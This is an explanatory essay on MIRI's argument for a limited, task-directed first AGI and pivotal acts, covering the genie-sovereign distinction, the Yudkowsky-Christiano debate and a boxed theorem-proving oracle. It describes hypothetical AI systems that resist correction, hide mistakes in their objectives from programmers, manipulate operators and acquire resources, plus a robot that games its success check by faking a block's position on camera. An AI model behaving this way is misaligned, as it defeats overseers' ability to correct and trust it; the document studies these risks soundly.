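# Task-Directed AGI and the Pivotal Act: MIRI's Case for a Limited First System

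## Background: Friendly AI, genies and sovereigns

A task-directed AGI is an artificial general intelligence (an AI that can reason and plan across most domains, as people do) designed to carry out a series of limited orders and stop after each one. The main argument for making such a system the first advanced AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser* (MIRI, 2017) gives the institute's mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. From about 2015, its researchers argued that the first advanced AI should do one bounded job, large enough to end the danger from other AI projects, and leave the rest to people rather than run the future on their behalf. MIRI had originally hoped to build a more ambitious system.

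### The first aim: a Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he described the design features that would make an AI benevolent, or "Friendly". He later called the goal such an AI should pursue coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought for longer and settled more of their disagreements, and then act on the answer without waiting for orders.

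People who were close to MIRI still disagree about how far it meant to build this system itself. In a LessWrong post, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) describes a MIRI plan from around 2013 to build a "world-altering" Friendly AI. He argues that the plan was bad even given what people knew then, partly because a small team could never be confident that it had found every hidden safety problem. Oliver Habryka, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, replied that in those years the plan had always centred on technical progress, a public research field and saner decision-makers. An October 2013 conversation published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2013) fits between the two accounts. In it, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope for approaching a random AGI project thirty years on. On that view, the builder had to be a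 project that already took the problem seriously, whether or not it was MIRI.

### Why human values looked so hard to specify

MIRI's arguments usually treat an advanced AI as an expected utility maximizer. A utility function assigns a number to every way the world might turn out. For each plan, the agent takes the number for each possible world, multiplies it by the probability of that world given the plan, and adds up the results. It then picks the plan with the highest total:

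EU(plan) = Σ P(world | plan) × U(world)

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats this as an ideal of good decision-making. No real machine could do the sum exactly, because there are too many possible actions.

The problem is what the utility function leaves out. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) imagine a team that asks an AI for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. One plan rents computers and searches efficiently through possible remedies. Another covers the planet with robotic laboratories that run experiments very fast but badly damage the biosphere. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the utility function gives 1 to any world with a cure by a certain date and 0 to any other, and that the first plan has a 90% chance of success and the second 92%. The maximizer picks the laboratories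 because they are more likely to succeed and damage to the biosphere doesn't lower the score. The designers can add a term for the biosphere, but anything else they forgot to include is still at risk in the same way.

A second difficulty is instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. A machine that is switched off can't cure diseases or make paperclips, and more money, computers and raw materials help with almost any project. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a sufficiently capable system will tend to protect its own existence and acquire resources because doing so helps it succeed at its assigned task, even without a built-in drive for either. They add that a system that understands its situation has an incentive to hide mistakes in its objective. Programmers who found a mistake would want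 to fix it, and the current objective is unlikely to be achieved once the system is pursuing a different one. This matters a good deal for MIRI's pessimism because ordinary engineering relies on finding and fixing faults, which such a system may resist.

So the objective has to be close to right before the system becomes powerful, and attempts to write down human values have gone badly. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, the legal scholar John Danaher (2014) discusses the best-known attempt, Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Because people come to harm all the time, a powerful and literal-minded robot might conclude that the safest course is to put everyone into an artificial coma. We could tighten the definition of harm to exclude comas, but Danaher argues that every moral rule we know of has terrible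 results in some cases, and that people avoid those cases by drawing on shared intuitions that an AI may lack.

Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, examined the strength of this argument in *Superintelligence 14* (2014). She pointed out that the familiar horror stories show only that a few people, thinking for a short time, fail to produce a watertight specification. They don't show what a thousand researchers could do in a decade. The general reason for pessimism is the thesis that value is fragile, meaning that a specification with one small error may be worth almost nothing, as a phone number with one wrong digit is. Grace noted that the degree to which this holds is controversial. MIRI's early aim and its later retreat both depend on the thesis. Coherent extrapolated volition was a way around the problem, since the designers would specify a procedure for finding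 out what people value and leave the answer to the machine. But a mistake in the procedure could be just as damaging.

### Bostrom's oracle, genie and sovereign

Bostrom's book also supplied the terms MIRI later used to describe its alternative. An oracle only answers questions. *Superintelligence* defines a genie as an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign, such as an AI that runs coherent extrapolated volition, has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives in the world.

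According to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Bostrom thought the line between genies and sovereigns was a fine one. Each type of AI could more or less emulate the others, so the types differ in their approach to keeping control rather than in what they can ultimately do. He also didn't think it was obvious which type is safest, since a genie depends on whoever gives the commands.

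Grace added her own doubt about how much human oversight helps. A genie might describe the results of a plan before acting, so that its operators (the people who give it orders and can stop it) could object. But a short description can't cover everything about the future, so the genie has to choose which details to mention. If it has subtly misunderstood the operators' values, it will point out the fatal detail only if it already suspects that they would mind. A preview therefore helps much less when the genie is wrong about their values without knowing it than when it is unsure about them. This is an argument against relying on approval alone, though a weaker one if the order is small enough that there are few subtle details to get wrong.

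Bostrom used the term "domesticity" for limiting an AI to small-scale activity. As Danaher reports, Bostrom thought it extremely difficult to specify how a superintelligence should behave in the world in general, because that means settling every trade-off in every situation. It might be feasible to specify how it should behave in one particular situation, and to motivate it to "confine itself to acting on a small scale, within a narrow context". Danaher worries that the AI's idea of a small scale would then have to match ours, which is a serious engineering problem in its own right. A member of Grace's reading group was surprised that Bostrom considered domesticity easier, since the same book explains how an AI with the modest goal of making exactly ten paperclips could end up covering the universe with computers. Modest goals don't automatically produce modest behaviour, and in much of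 its later technical work MIRI tried to find out what else is needed.

### The step down to tasks

Yudkowsky set out the alternative in a long series of articles written between about 2015 and 2017 on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult subjects. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* equates its subject with Bostrom's genie and adds the condition that the system must be able to complete each order with bounded effort and resources. Yudkowsky expected several advantages over a sovereign. The system could ask its operators questions before and during the work. It would need only enough power for the job, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit. And a safe description of "cure cancer", including all the ways of not killing the patients, may be easier to convey than a complete description of what is good. He wrote that the change might reduce the problem from "impossibly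 difficult" to "insanely difficult", while leaving the AI strong enough for a pivotal act, an action that makes a large positive difference to the very long-run future.

He also advised researchers to think about sovereigns first, as a source of test cases, even if they no longer plan to build one. Many of the important problems become apparent only when one imagines an AI that acts alone and for the long term, and someone who starts from a limited system is likely to dismiss them too early. He therefore recommended listing everything that could go wrong with a sovereign, then checking whether each problem becomes easier when the AI is limited to tasks.

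In the comments below the article, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about whether a genie would be much easier to build than a sovereign. Christiano, an alignment researcher, favoured what he called act-based agents, which predict which actions their users would approve of. Yudkowsky compared a genie that takes short-term orders under a general instruction to avoid needless impact with a sovereign that decides for itself what is good in the long run. He thought it more than 50% likely that the sovereign would be much harder to build. He also gave some probability to the opposite case, in which nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies at all, and building a sovereign would take only about 1% more work.

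Christiano thought this was the wrong comparison. He proposed taking any genie that is safe with human involvement and modifying it so that it usually predicts what its operators would say and only occasionally asks them. The modified version would fail catastrophically only if the original would have, or if it predicted badly. He thought bad predictions would mostly lead to ordinary mistakes, because no reasonable predictor would expect its user to issue instructions that lead to the user's own death. He also thought that actually consulting people on every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano had assumed the hard part was already solved. A design that does useful pivotal things and never kills anyone unless it makes a factual error would already be a full solution to Friendly AI in principle, and nobody had written one down. He expected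 it to be much easier to have a cautious genie make a burrito than to have a machine predict everything people would think about the long-term effects of burrito-making AI on society.

Neither persuaded the other. Christiano's point about consultation is a stronger objection to a world that relies on genies for everything than to one that needs a genie for a single job. The central question was whether "avoid large effects" is simpler to specify than "do what people would want", and Yudkowsky presented his answer as a guess.

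### From a list of problems to a strategy, 2016 to 2017

By 2016 the guess was turning into a research programme. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, dated 15 March, Yudkowsky (2016) writes that MIRI and related organisations had "recently become more interested" in sponsoring technical work of this kind. His running example is an AI that one can safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink. It must not fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, or paint everything in sight in case some of it counts as a car. It also must not use white paint because white is cheaper and looks pink under pink light. The page then divides the requirement to "just paint the cars" into separate problems that researchers could begin to study on existing systems or with simple mathematics.

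MIRI (2016) announced on 4 May, in *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus*, that three researchers, half of its team, would spend most of their time for at least a year on aligning advanced machine-learning systems. Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch published the agenda on 27 July. It divides alignment work into value specification, which means making it easier to state the intended goal, and error tolerance, which means designing systems that avoid large side effects and bad incentives even when the stated goal is somewhat wrong. For both, Taylor and colleagues require solutions that still hold for systems far more capable than any that existed, and that do not depend on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

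The agenda has eight topics. Three concern systems that stay close to human judgement:

- noticing when the training data leave a question open, and asking
- imitating people at complex work
- helping an overseer to assess what the system has done

The other five are for systems that pursue goals in the world with less supervision:

- goals about the world itself rather than about sensor readings
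- conservative concepts, which exclude odd borderline cases
- impact measures, which discourage side effects
- mild optimization, which means stopping once the job is done well enough
- removing the usual incentives to deceive operators or compete for resources

MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the post that announced the agenda, illustrates the difference between asking and being conservative with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and must decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that asks notices that it is unsure whether cats are food and consults someone, while a conservative robot assumes that they are not. The same post lists "impact measures" and "domesticity" as two names for one concept, which connects MIRI's technical work directly to Bostrom's suggestion. MIRI hoped that a system with several of these features would deserve much more confidence than one with a single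 feature, and that some topics would remain viable if others proved unsolvable.

This was a change of emphasis, since about half of MIRI's research time stayed with its older, more theoretical programme. In its strategy update of 5 August 2016, MIRI nevertheless described error tolerance and value specification as much higher priorities for the year, though it expected only modest progress on them. In the LessWrong discussion of Wei Dai's post, one commenter remembers an intentional switch around this time from a Friendly sovereign to a minimal science-and-engineering AI that would stabilise the world, but is unsure of the exact date. By February 2017, when his article *Limited AGI* was last edited, Yudkowsky was asking how far one could restrict such a system's powers. He had again run into the problem of instrumental convergence, because gaining capability is useful for so many purposes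 that designers would have to suppress the tendency to do so in every part of the system.

MIRI published its strategic case last, on 1 December 2017, as part of its fundraising appeal. The case is a list that works backwards from a good long-run future to a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities it needs to end the period of danger. Some readers thought the list was MIRI's own plan of work. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explained that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things went well, and that MIRI was not itself trying to develop AGI.

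## The argument from a good long-run future back to one bounded task

To write its 2017 list, MIRI started with the outcome it wanted and asked what the likeliest way of reaching it would be. Its researchers then asked the same question about that answer, and went on until they arrived at something people could already work on. The result has eight steps, and each depends on the one below it:

1. People work out the best possible long-run future, for all sentient beings, and bring it about.
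2. A stable period gives them time to gain the knowledge and judgement they need for this.
3. Someone ends the acute risk period, the time during which some actor could soon cause an existential catastrophe with AI.
4. They do so with a technology that reduces the risk.
5. Task-directed AGI systems develop that technology.
6. Developers build a minimal aligned AGI.
7. A well-run project has a lead over its rivals (7a) and understands in detail how its own system works (7b).
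8. Leading researchers have steered the field towards designs that are easy to understand and align.

An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

### Why the first system should stop

MIRI thought that people can't yet say much with confidence about what a good long-term future looks like, and that anyone who rushed to settle on one vision of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes, both in choosing the goal and in carrying it out. A sovereign could suffer from both kinds of mistake, because it immediately pursues whatever long-range goal its builders gave it, and if it is powerful enough, nobody can correct it afterwards. A system that does one job and then halts leaves open the question of what long-term future to aim for.

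The first AGI would therefore give people more time. MIRI suggested that decision-makers might use that time to develop better judgement, and researchers might use it to solve the alignment problem for fully autonomous systems. MIRI had thus only postponed the sovereign, to a period when its builders could spend decades on it if necessary.

A defender of coherent extrapolated volition could answer that the stable period happens inside the computation, so nobody has to make today's opinions permanent. But people would still have to choose the procedure, write it down and check it during the same few hurried years, with no second attempt. Stopping after one task also postpones the choice of procedure.

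The plan assumes that people will decide better with more time, and that their options will stay open in the meantime. Both assumptions could fail. A government or company that can stop every dangerous AI project on Earth may also be able to stop people from changing their minds about who should have that power. Or the world might emerge from the danger too cautious to ever decide anything. Events such as a race to claim resources in space could also force the choice early. The essay *How to make the future better*, which covers how to improve the future as well as how to avoid losing it, recommends delaying any event that risks forcing civilisation onto one path. It also warns that some of its proposals may conflict with reducing existential risk, so some decisions may involve a trade-off between reflection and safety.

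MIRI put the danger first because it expected irreversible decisions under strong time pressure to turn out catastrophically badly. The model behind this step comes from a paper that MIRI recommended to its readers. If each AI project carries some existential risk, argues Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until someone ends the period of risk. With a risk p for each of n projects, and independent risks, the chance of surviving them all is

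P(survival) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each project independently had a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, to use an invented figure, the chance of avoiding one would be about 60% after ten projects and about 8% after fifty. However careful one project is, it can't change that result unless it also reduces the risk from the others.

The argument depends on p staying roughly constant. If the risk started at 5% and halved with every project, because developers learned from one another, the chance of surviving any number of projects would stay above 90%, and the danger would end without anyone acting to end it. Risk may not fall this easily because, according to Dewey, many projects may be unable or unwilling to adopt a robust solution to the problem of controlling an AI. The solution wouldn't lower the risk from projects that didn't use it.

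### Why a technology, and why an AGI to develop it

MIRI expected that ending the risk period would take new technology, and wrote that any of several plausible future technologies would be enough, but didn't name them. Issa Rice, who questioned MIRI in the comments on *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, guessed that it meant whole brain emulation (simulating a person's brain in detail on a computer) and ways of raising human intelligence.

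Dewey's paper covers four kinds of strategy: international coordination, a sovereign AI, a project that uses AI as a tool, and some other decisive technological advantage. MIRI's argument follows the third. It would fail if governments could agree to stop dangerous projects and could use existing means to verify compliance, since nobody would then need an AGI to make the world safe from AGI. In 2017 MIRI considered international agreement a less likely route at best, but it later moved towards it.

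MIRI also expected AGI, whether built by a small startup or a multinational collaboration, to arrive before any other technology that could end the risk period. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the staff still gave a medium-to-high probability to there being no AGI by, for example, 2035, but they thought an earlier date moderately more likely than they had a year or two before. Short timelines support this expectation because they leave less time for brain emulation or anything else to come first, but they also make the later steps in the argument harder, since those require years of patient work on alignment.

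MIRI then claimed that if anyone can use early AGI systems safely at all, a project should be able to automate a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks that are enough to end the risk period. This is perhaps the largest jump in the list. A system might be safe for designing a better battery but unsafe for any job big enough to matter, because the bigger job requires broader knowledge, longer plans or more contact with people. Causing a catastrophe may also take less capability than preventing one, in which case a careless project would have a dangerous system before a careful project had a useful one.

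### What "minimal" means

MIRI expected alignment to be very difficult and additional capabilities to make it substantially harder, so it thought success much more likely if developers aimed for the bare minimum needed to end the acute risk period. Rob Bensinger of MIRI reasoned in *Two clarifications* that every capability a developer has to align adds some difficulty and more points of failure. If, purely for illustration, each capability had an independent 10% chance of hiding a fatal flaw, a system with four capabilities would have about a 66% chance of being free of such flaws, and a system with twelve about a 28% chance. Real flaws would hardly be independent, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on that.

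Bensinger had met people who mistook the eight steps for MIRI's own plan of work, and others who read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned". The second group thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little alignment work as they could get away with and then deploy at once, or that it was offering a weak system as an alternative to a highly reliable one. He replied that MIRI wanted developers to put alignment first, over-engineer the system for safety, and also give it no more capability than the job requires. A good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turns out much smarter than anyone intended.

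One reader asked whether developers could leave a known safety problem unsolved and run the system below the scale at which they expected the problem to appear. The reply was that a project that has to rely heavily on this for its first AGI is probably in a really bad state. A more promising system doesn't search for solutions to problems its developers don't want solved, while a worse one does search and fails only because they gave it too little hardware. If the developers misjudge how much hardware is safe, the worse system becomes dangerous, whereas the better one should mostly just finish its permitted work sooner.

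Another reader doubted that a minimal AGI could exist. Someone who understands arithmetic can build a machine that adds numbers of any size, and someone who doesn't will build a useless one, so there is no minimal adding machine. If general intelligence also has a simple core, the first system that works might be far more capable than its builders needed. The gradual and uneven progress of neural networks since then counts against the extreme form of this objection. A milder form has held up better, because training a large model on a broad range of text gives it many abilities at once, and its developers can't add them one at a time.

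Rice also asked how a minimal aligned AGI differs from a task-directed one, and whether MIRI now wanted to build the first in order to build the second. The list reads most naturally as describing a single system, with "minimal" referring to how much it can do and "task-directed" to how people give it goals. But Rice fairly complained that MIRI had gone from aiming straight at a sovereign to aiming at a limited system first without, as far as Rice could tell, ever properly explaining the change. In early 2017 MIRI had listed task-directed AGI among the subjects of forthcoming write-ups. In late 2018 or later, Bensinger was still explaining that MIRI had tried several times to find wording it felt comfortable publishing and had failed.

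### A project that understands its own system

Aligning even a minimal system takes time, so MIRI wanted the project building it to be far enough ahead of its rivals to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI also set conditions on the project's security, leadership and motives, and did not believe any existing project met them all. This step of the argument fails if rivals are only a few months behind, because each extra month of checking then raises the chance that a less careful project finishes first.

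MIRI also required what it called a white-boxed understanding of the system. Developers should know how the system divides up a problem, which part is working on what, and how the parts interact. They should be able to explain all of its advanced computation, as a security engineer can explain why a well-designed program has no unforeseen holes. They should state and check every basic assumption behind that explanation, and avoid any change that would leave them unable to give it.

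Nobody has this kind of account of a large neural network. The post *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) describes the AI company Anthropic's approach as applying every available method, whether it looks inside the model or only at its behaviour, and hoping that this will be enough. According to the post, Anthropic's own published assessments show that justified confidence in its models' alignment is falling. This is a critic's reading, but even a far more favourable one would leave current developers well short of MIRI's standard.

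The last step explains why MIRI worked on theory. It did not expect that most approaches to AGI could be aligned after the fact without delays of several years, so researchers would have to prefer understandable designs from early on. MIRI aimed its own research at this step and openly reported slow progress on the most relevant part. In its 2017 update, it scored its research progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). It had predicted a 3 for both error tolerance and value specification in 2016, but gave itself a 1 and a 2 respectively. Nate Soares, its executive director, predicted a 1 for both in 2017.

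By the time of *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022), researchers had turned to steering large models mainly through methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This shapes a model's behavior without requiring anyone to understand how the model produces it. If MIRI was right that such systems are very hard to align afterwards, the chain failed at the step MIRI had been working on.

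### How much weight the whole chain can bear

MIRI called the eight steps its "mainline" scenario, meaning the most plausible explanation it could find if things do turn out well. Such a scenario can still be very unlikely to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven links between neighbouring steps has a 70% probability of holding, given the ones before it. The chain then has about an 8% probability of succeeding. If all other routes to a good outcome add up to 5%, the chain still accounts for more than 60% of the total probability of a good outcome. MIRI added in a footnote that other paths were probable enough to deserve some of the world's resources.

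Working backwards by picking the likeliest cause at each step can also miss a route whose steps each look second-best but fit together well. The method presupposes, too, that success takes a particular sequence of deliberate achievements, which *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* disputes. It argues that a plan is appropriate when failure is nearly certain by default and success means hitting several targets that nobody would hit by accident, as in starting a company. It suggests there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem hardly grow and make no surprising discoveries. The strength of the case for a single decisive task therefore depends on how pessimistic one is about everything else. Anyone who shares the *Playbook*'s view will prefer a set of separate measures, each of which helps somewhat in many situations,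 to a sequence of steps that is worth little if one fails.

### Four reasons to expect a task to be easier

Even if every other step in the argument holds, the plan works only if a limited system is easier to make safe than a sovereign. Arbital gives four reasons to expect this, and each depends on a condition.

The chance to ask questions helps only if the system notices an ambiguity. Yudkowsky gives the example of a set of photographs in which camouflaged tanks always appear on sunny days and empty forests always on cloudy ones. A machine trained to separate the two groups might be detecting tanks, sunshine or the brightness of the image, and brightness is by far the simplest rule. He wanted the machine to recognize that more than one simple concept fits the pictures, and to ask its operators which one they meant. Operators can answer that question, but they would be much less able to answer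 a sovereign's questions about the distant future.

A task-directed AGI can also have limited abilities. Arbital describes a "behaviorist genie", which would understand the material world extremely well, perhaps well enough to invent nanotechnology, but would model human minds little or not at all. It would therefore have difficulty working out how to manipulate its operators. This helps only if the limits hold, and a capable system may have reasons to get around them.

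The third reason is that a task ends, after a limited amount of effort within a limited region of space and time. This helps only if further work adds no value once the task is complete. "Make as many pink cars as possible" doesn't meet this condition, because each additional car adds to the score. "Paint the cars now on Earth pink" can meet it, although a machine might still find reasons to keep working, for example by checking the paint forever.

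Finally, the goal may be simpler to identify. But the operators must first find a job that is valuable and large enough, so they must provide some of the foresight that a sovereign would have supplied. They also face a continuing temptation to misuse the system.

The policy essay Keep the Future Human partly supports this view, since it describes passive and obedient systems as more predictable than sovereign ones. But it also holds that any aligned AI has to care about what people want, not merely act as if it does. Giving an AI a bounded task does little to make it care, so if that is most of the difficulty, the four advantages are real but small.

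### Christiano's pseudo-genie

In the Arbital discussion, Christiano argued that a genie and one of his act-based agents both take short-term objectives from humans, the genie by asking and the agent by predicting the answer. He therefore saw the genie's only advantage as avoiding errors in predicting its operators' answers, which he thought provided "relatively little safety at a great cost".

His pseudo-genie makes the comparison exact. Take any genie that behaves safely with people involved. Wherever the original would consult someone, or give them an opportunity to step in, the pseudo-genie does so with a small probability. The rest of the time it predicts the response and carries on as if it had received it. Christiano made two claims about the result:

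- The weak claim is that the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie would have failed too.
- The strong claim is that, as long as the operators behave sensibly, an inaccurate prediction leads to catastrophe only if it is one that seems obviously and badly wrong.

He set aside one exception, in which the machine comes to believe it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the operator, and so makes bizarre predictions.

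The strong claim rests on an argument from Christiano's Arbital article about act-based agents. He pictured a massive crater of good-enough interpretations of human preferences surrounding the correct one. A machine that lands anywhere in the crater will consult its users and refrain from manipulating them, which over time brings it closer to what they want. He acknowledged that such a machine has only as much foresight as its users, who must use help from other AI systems to avoid falling too far behind its abilities.

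A real genie can demand a great deal of human effort because decisions multiply. To make one long-term decision well, people may need advice from other AI systems, which in turn need people to make decisions for them. If each decision requires ten more, a single order leads to 10,000 decisions after four levels. Christiano argued that human effort can therefore grow exponentially, which is much worse than a fixed hundredfold increase. People can manage a task that breaks down into a few hundred decisions, but they may not be able to manage one that involves redesigning an industry.

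Christiano also questioned a basic premise of the case for limited systems. Yudkowsky hoped to instruct a genie directly to avoid needless effects, but Christiano didn't see how a machine could carry out instructions safely unless it could predict what its user would count as harm. If he is right, the genie depends on good predictions about people just as the pseudo-genie does.

Yudkowsky answered by comparing two instructions. Under the first, the machine avoids affecting things needlessly and reports any large effects it expects, so that people can check them. Under the second, it predicts what people would consider harmful and avoids only that, and its predictions are known to be so good that checking them would be pointless. The first lets the machine err on the safe side, since avoiding harmless effects or asking unnecessary questions only wastes time. He identified the second with Bostrom's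 sovereign, so his figure of more than 50% doesn't quite address Christiano's comparison. The pseudo-genie works on short-term orders and still consults people occasionally, and Yudkowsky gave no probability for how much harder it would be than a genie.

Yudkowsky (2015) addressed the pseudo-genie itself and mostly accepted the weak claim, provided that "accurate" means actually correct and not just reasonable given the data. To show the difference, he imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and a machine can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls, and the machine predicts "red" again, which is a sensible inference but an absurd mistake to the person. Yudkowsky thought that some human preferences are like the tenth barrel, because no amount of earlier evidence settles what they are, and he regarded such cases as the reason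 for keeping people involved.

Small errors can also add up. Suppose an operator would raise some vital point in about one out of a hundred rounds of commands. A machine that always predicts the most likely response will leave the point out every time. Each prediction is 99% likely to be right, but over a hundred independent rounds there is about a 63% chance that the real operator would have raised the point at least once. A machine that sampled its predictions in proportion to their probabilities would avoid this problem, but it would still need to estimate the probability of a rare objection correctly, and it would have little data on rare objections.

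By the end, Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer in their views than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky agreed that if a genie could predict its orders reliably and completely, turning it into a working pseudo-genie would take much less effort than building it had. But he didn't expect the genies worth building to predict people that well at critical moments. A behaviorist genie, for example, could hardly do it at all. He also suspected a deeper difference in outlook. He compared building a safe superhuman AI on the first try to building a space shuttle that one faulty seal can destroy, and he thought Christiano had less of a sense that many minor structural problems add up to disaster.

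### What evidence would divide them

In the comments on Yudkowsky's page of open problems, Christiano proposed having machines learn nearly every safety requirement, including the avoidance of large side effects, from human judgements. Experiments would then show which requirements were hard to learn. He added that hand-written solutions had a worse record in AI than learned ones. Yudkowsky was happy for people to try both approaches in parallel, but worried that nobody could test the disagreement before the mission-critical stage. Christiano could reply that better prediction would fix any misbehaviour in simple systems, while Yudkowsky could reply to any good behaviour that the tests resembled the training too closely.

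An experiment mentioned on the same page could support either Yudkowsky or Christiano. Researchers showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to produce whatever it would recognise as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, but in a position where it appeared on camera to be inside. As the commenter recalled it, the problem went away once the researchers gave the robot information about the position of its joints. So training the robot to meet its own test of success exposed an error in that test, as Yudkowsky feared, and a little more information fixed it, as Christiano would have expected.

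Ryan Carey, commenting on Christiano's article, pointed out that actions close to those people normally take may well be good enough, so a machine that copies people by sampling from their usual behaviour is fairly safe. A machine that searches for the highest-scoring action may instead find an unusual one for which the prediction is badly wrong. Modern language models can usually predict what people would object to in everyday situations, which supports Christiano's view that the obvious judgements are easy to learn. But it is much weaker evidence about how reliable those judgements are when a strong planner is looking for exceptions.

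A more direct test would be to train one system to predict people's approval and have a second search for plans that the first predicts they will approve. People would then examine the winning plans with plenty of time and help. If Christiano is right, making the search stronger should produce few plans that people reject on inspection, and those few should be mostly harmless. If Yudkowsky is right, a stronger search should find more and more plans that win approval by mistake. Researchers could also instruct the same planner to keep its effects small and see whether that instruction fails earlier or later than the prediction of harm.

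Such a test needs examiners who can recognise a bad plan, which becomes harder as the planner improves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* addresses this problem. It found encouraging signs that people can use present models to study the supervision of superhuman systems, and added to the evidence that language models can help people with difficult tasks. This is relevant to Christiano's requirement that users keep up with their machines. Yudkowsky's worry about the mission-critical stage remains, because researchers can only score such experiments on questions whose answers somebody already knows.

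## Which tasks would be large enough to count

A task that a limited AI can do safely helps MIRI's plan only if it is a pivotal act, which Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Nobody can measure effects that far ahead, so in practice researchers ask whether the act would settle the outcome in humanity's favour or drastically raise the chance of a good one. The opposite of a pivotal act is an existential catastrophe. Curing cancer is neither, because it would save millions of lives every year but would not change the chance of unaligned AI arriving afterwards.

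### Why Yudkowsky guarded the term

Yudkowsky asked people to keep to the narrow sense because he expected them to stretch it. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". A researcher could work on making smarter-than-human AI safe, but might get nowhere. A paper about self-driving trucks and unemployment is more comfortable to write, because the researcher knows how to finish it. The researcher can then argue in the application that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build AI. Each step may be true, but trucking jobs are one of many influences on growth, and growth is one of many influences on how countries get along. If each of the three steps passes on, say, 5% of the effect, only one part in 8,000 reaches the AI race.

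He saw this as a bait and switch, in which the enormous stakes attract money that then pays for work universities would have done anyway. His test is whether an act changes the situation by itself or only adds a little to something with many other sources, such as economic growth or goodwill between nations.

Some readers on LessWrong disliked the rule. One objected that nobody can declare a use of a phrase discourteous, and suspected that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage Arbital reports were about half a dozen people in MIRI's office. Others thought that the meaning of a phrase made of such ordinary words was bound to drift, and that a duller phrase would have needed less protection. By 2022 people were applying it to anything that might delay AGI by a few years. A delay can count, but only with a plan for using it, because otherwise the same danger comes back later. For example,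 a delay of six years is enough if a second plan will succeed provided humanity survives that long.

Until November 2021, an event was "pivotal" if it decided the outcome in either direction, so the term also covered disasters such as an AI taking over the universe. This caused trouble with questions like "how hard are pivotal acts?", because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. Yudkowsky agreed to a change, and Arbital has since reserved "pivotal" for good events and used "astronomically significant" for both kinds. One reader noted that bombing every chip factory on Earth would now be a borderline case, and that whether any act proves pivotal seems to depend on somebody solving alignment afterwards. That is true if one takes the billion years literally, but it matters less if the standard is a drastic rise in the probability of success, since an act can meet that standard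 and still be followed by failure.

### A theorem-proving oracle

It is easy to make an AI that is perfectly safe but no help. Yudkowsky's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* gives another example, an AI that may be far more intelligent than any person but can only prove theorems. Its operators seal it in a shielded box and give it a mathematical statement. It writes a proof and passes it to a verifier, a simple program that runs in a separate sandbox and whose code the AI has never seen. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, then deletes the proof.

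The operators therefore never read anything the AI has written. After a thousand questions they have received at most a thousand bits, about as much information as a short sentence. If the verifier works, it never accepts a false theorem, so the AI can influence an answer only by withholding a proof of a true one. This gives it very little ability to deceive or persuade anyone. Yudkowsky thought such a system might be containable in a strong sense, meaning that it would have no kinds of options its designers didn't know about.

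Nobody has a plan for saving the world with an oracle that only proves which statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory. Humanity can't agree to build only theorem-provers indefinitely, and owning one doesn't stop anybody else from building a different kind of AI. Before the oracle could prove that a more powerful AI was safe, someone would have to produce the AI's design and express "safe" as a formula, which is most of the alignment problem. Faster mathematics would help alignment researchers a little, but it would help everybody else too. Yudkowsky said that if anyone thought of a decisive use for the oracle, MIRI would make it a high-priority line of research.

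He posed the general problem as a search for a task that makes great progress against the danger and suits some kind of restricted AI. One possibility is a task whose finished state is exceptionally easy to describe in a utility function. Another is a task for an AI that runs only algorithms people already understand and never improves itself. A third is a task where the AI has as few options as the oracle, but one of them is a trustworthy solution that people could not have found otherwise. A proof could be such a solution, because it can be very hard to find and still easy to check, but nobody had a proof that would end the danger.

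### The deck of cards

Some people doubted that companies would build general AI, since most customers want voice assistants. Yudkowsky answered by comparing AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Most cards are ordinary AI systems, which play chess or trade shares. The aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for bad ones, and the dealing continues until an ace or some other card ends the game. Voice assistants are ordinary cards, so however many companies build first, a superintelligence could still come later.

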